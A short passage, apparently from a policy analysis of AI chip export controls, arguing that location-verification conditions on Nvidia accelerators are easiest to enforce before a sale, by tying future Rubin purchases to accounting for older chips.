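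Conditions are also easiest to enforce before a sale. Nvidia could offer location software for H100s that are already abroad, but a smuggler's customer has no reason to install it. A legitimate operator that wants to buy Rubin chips next year does have a reason, because BIS or Nvidia could require it to account for its older chips before it can buy new ones.
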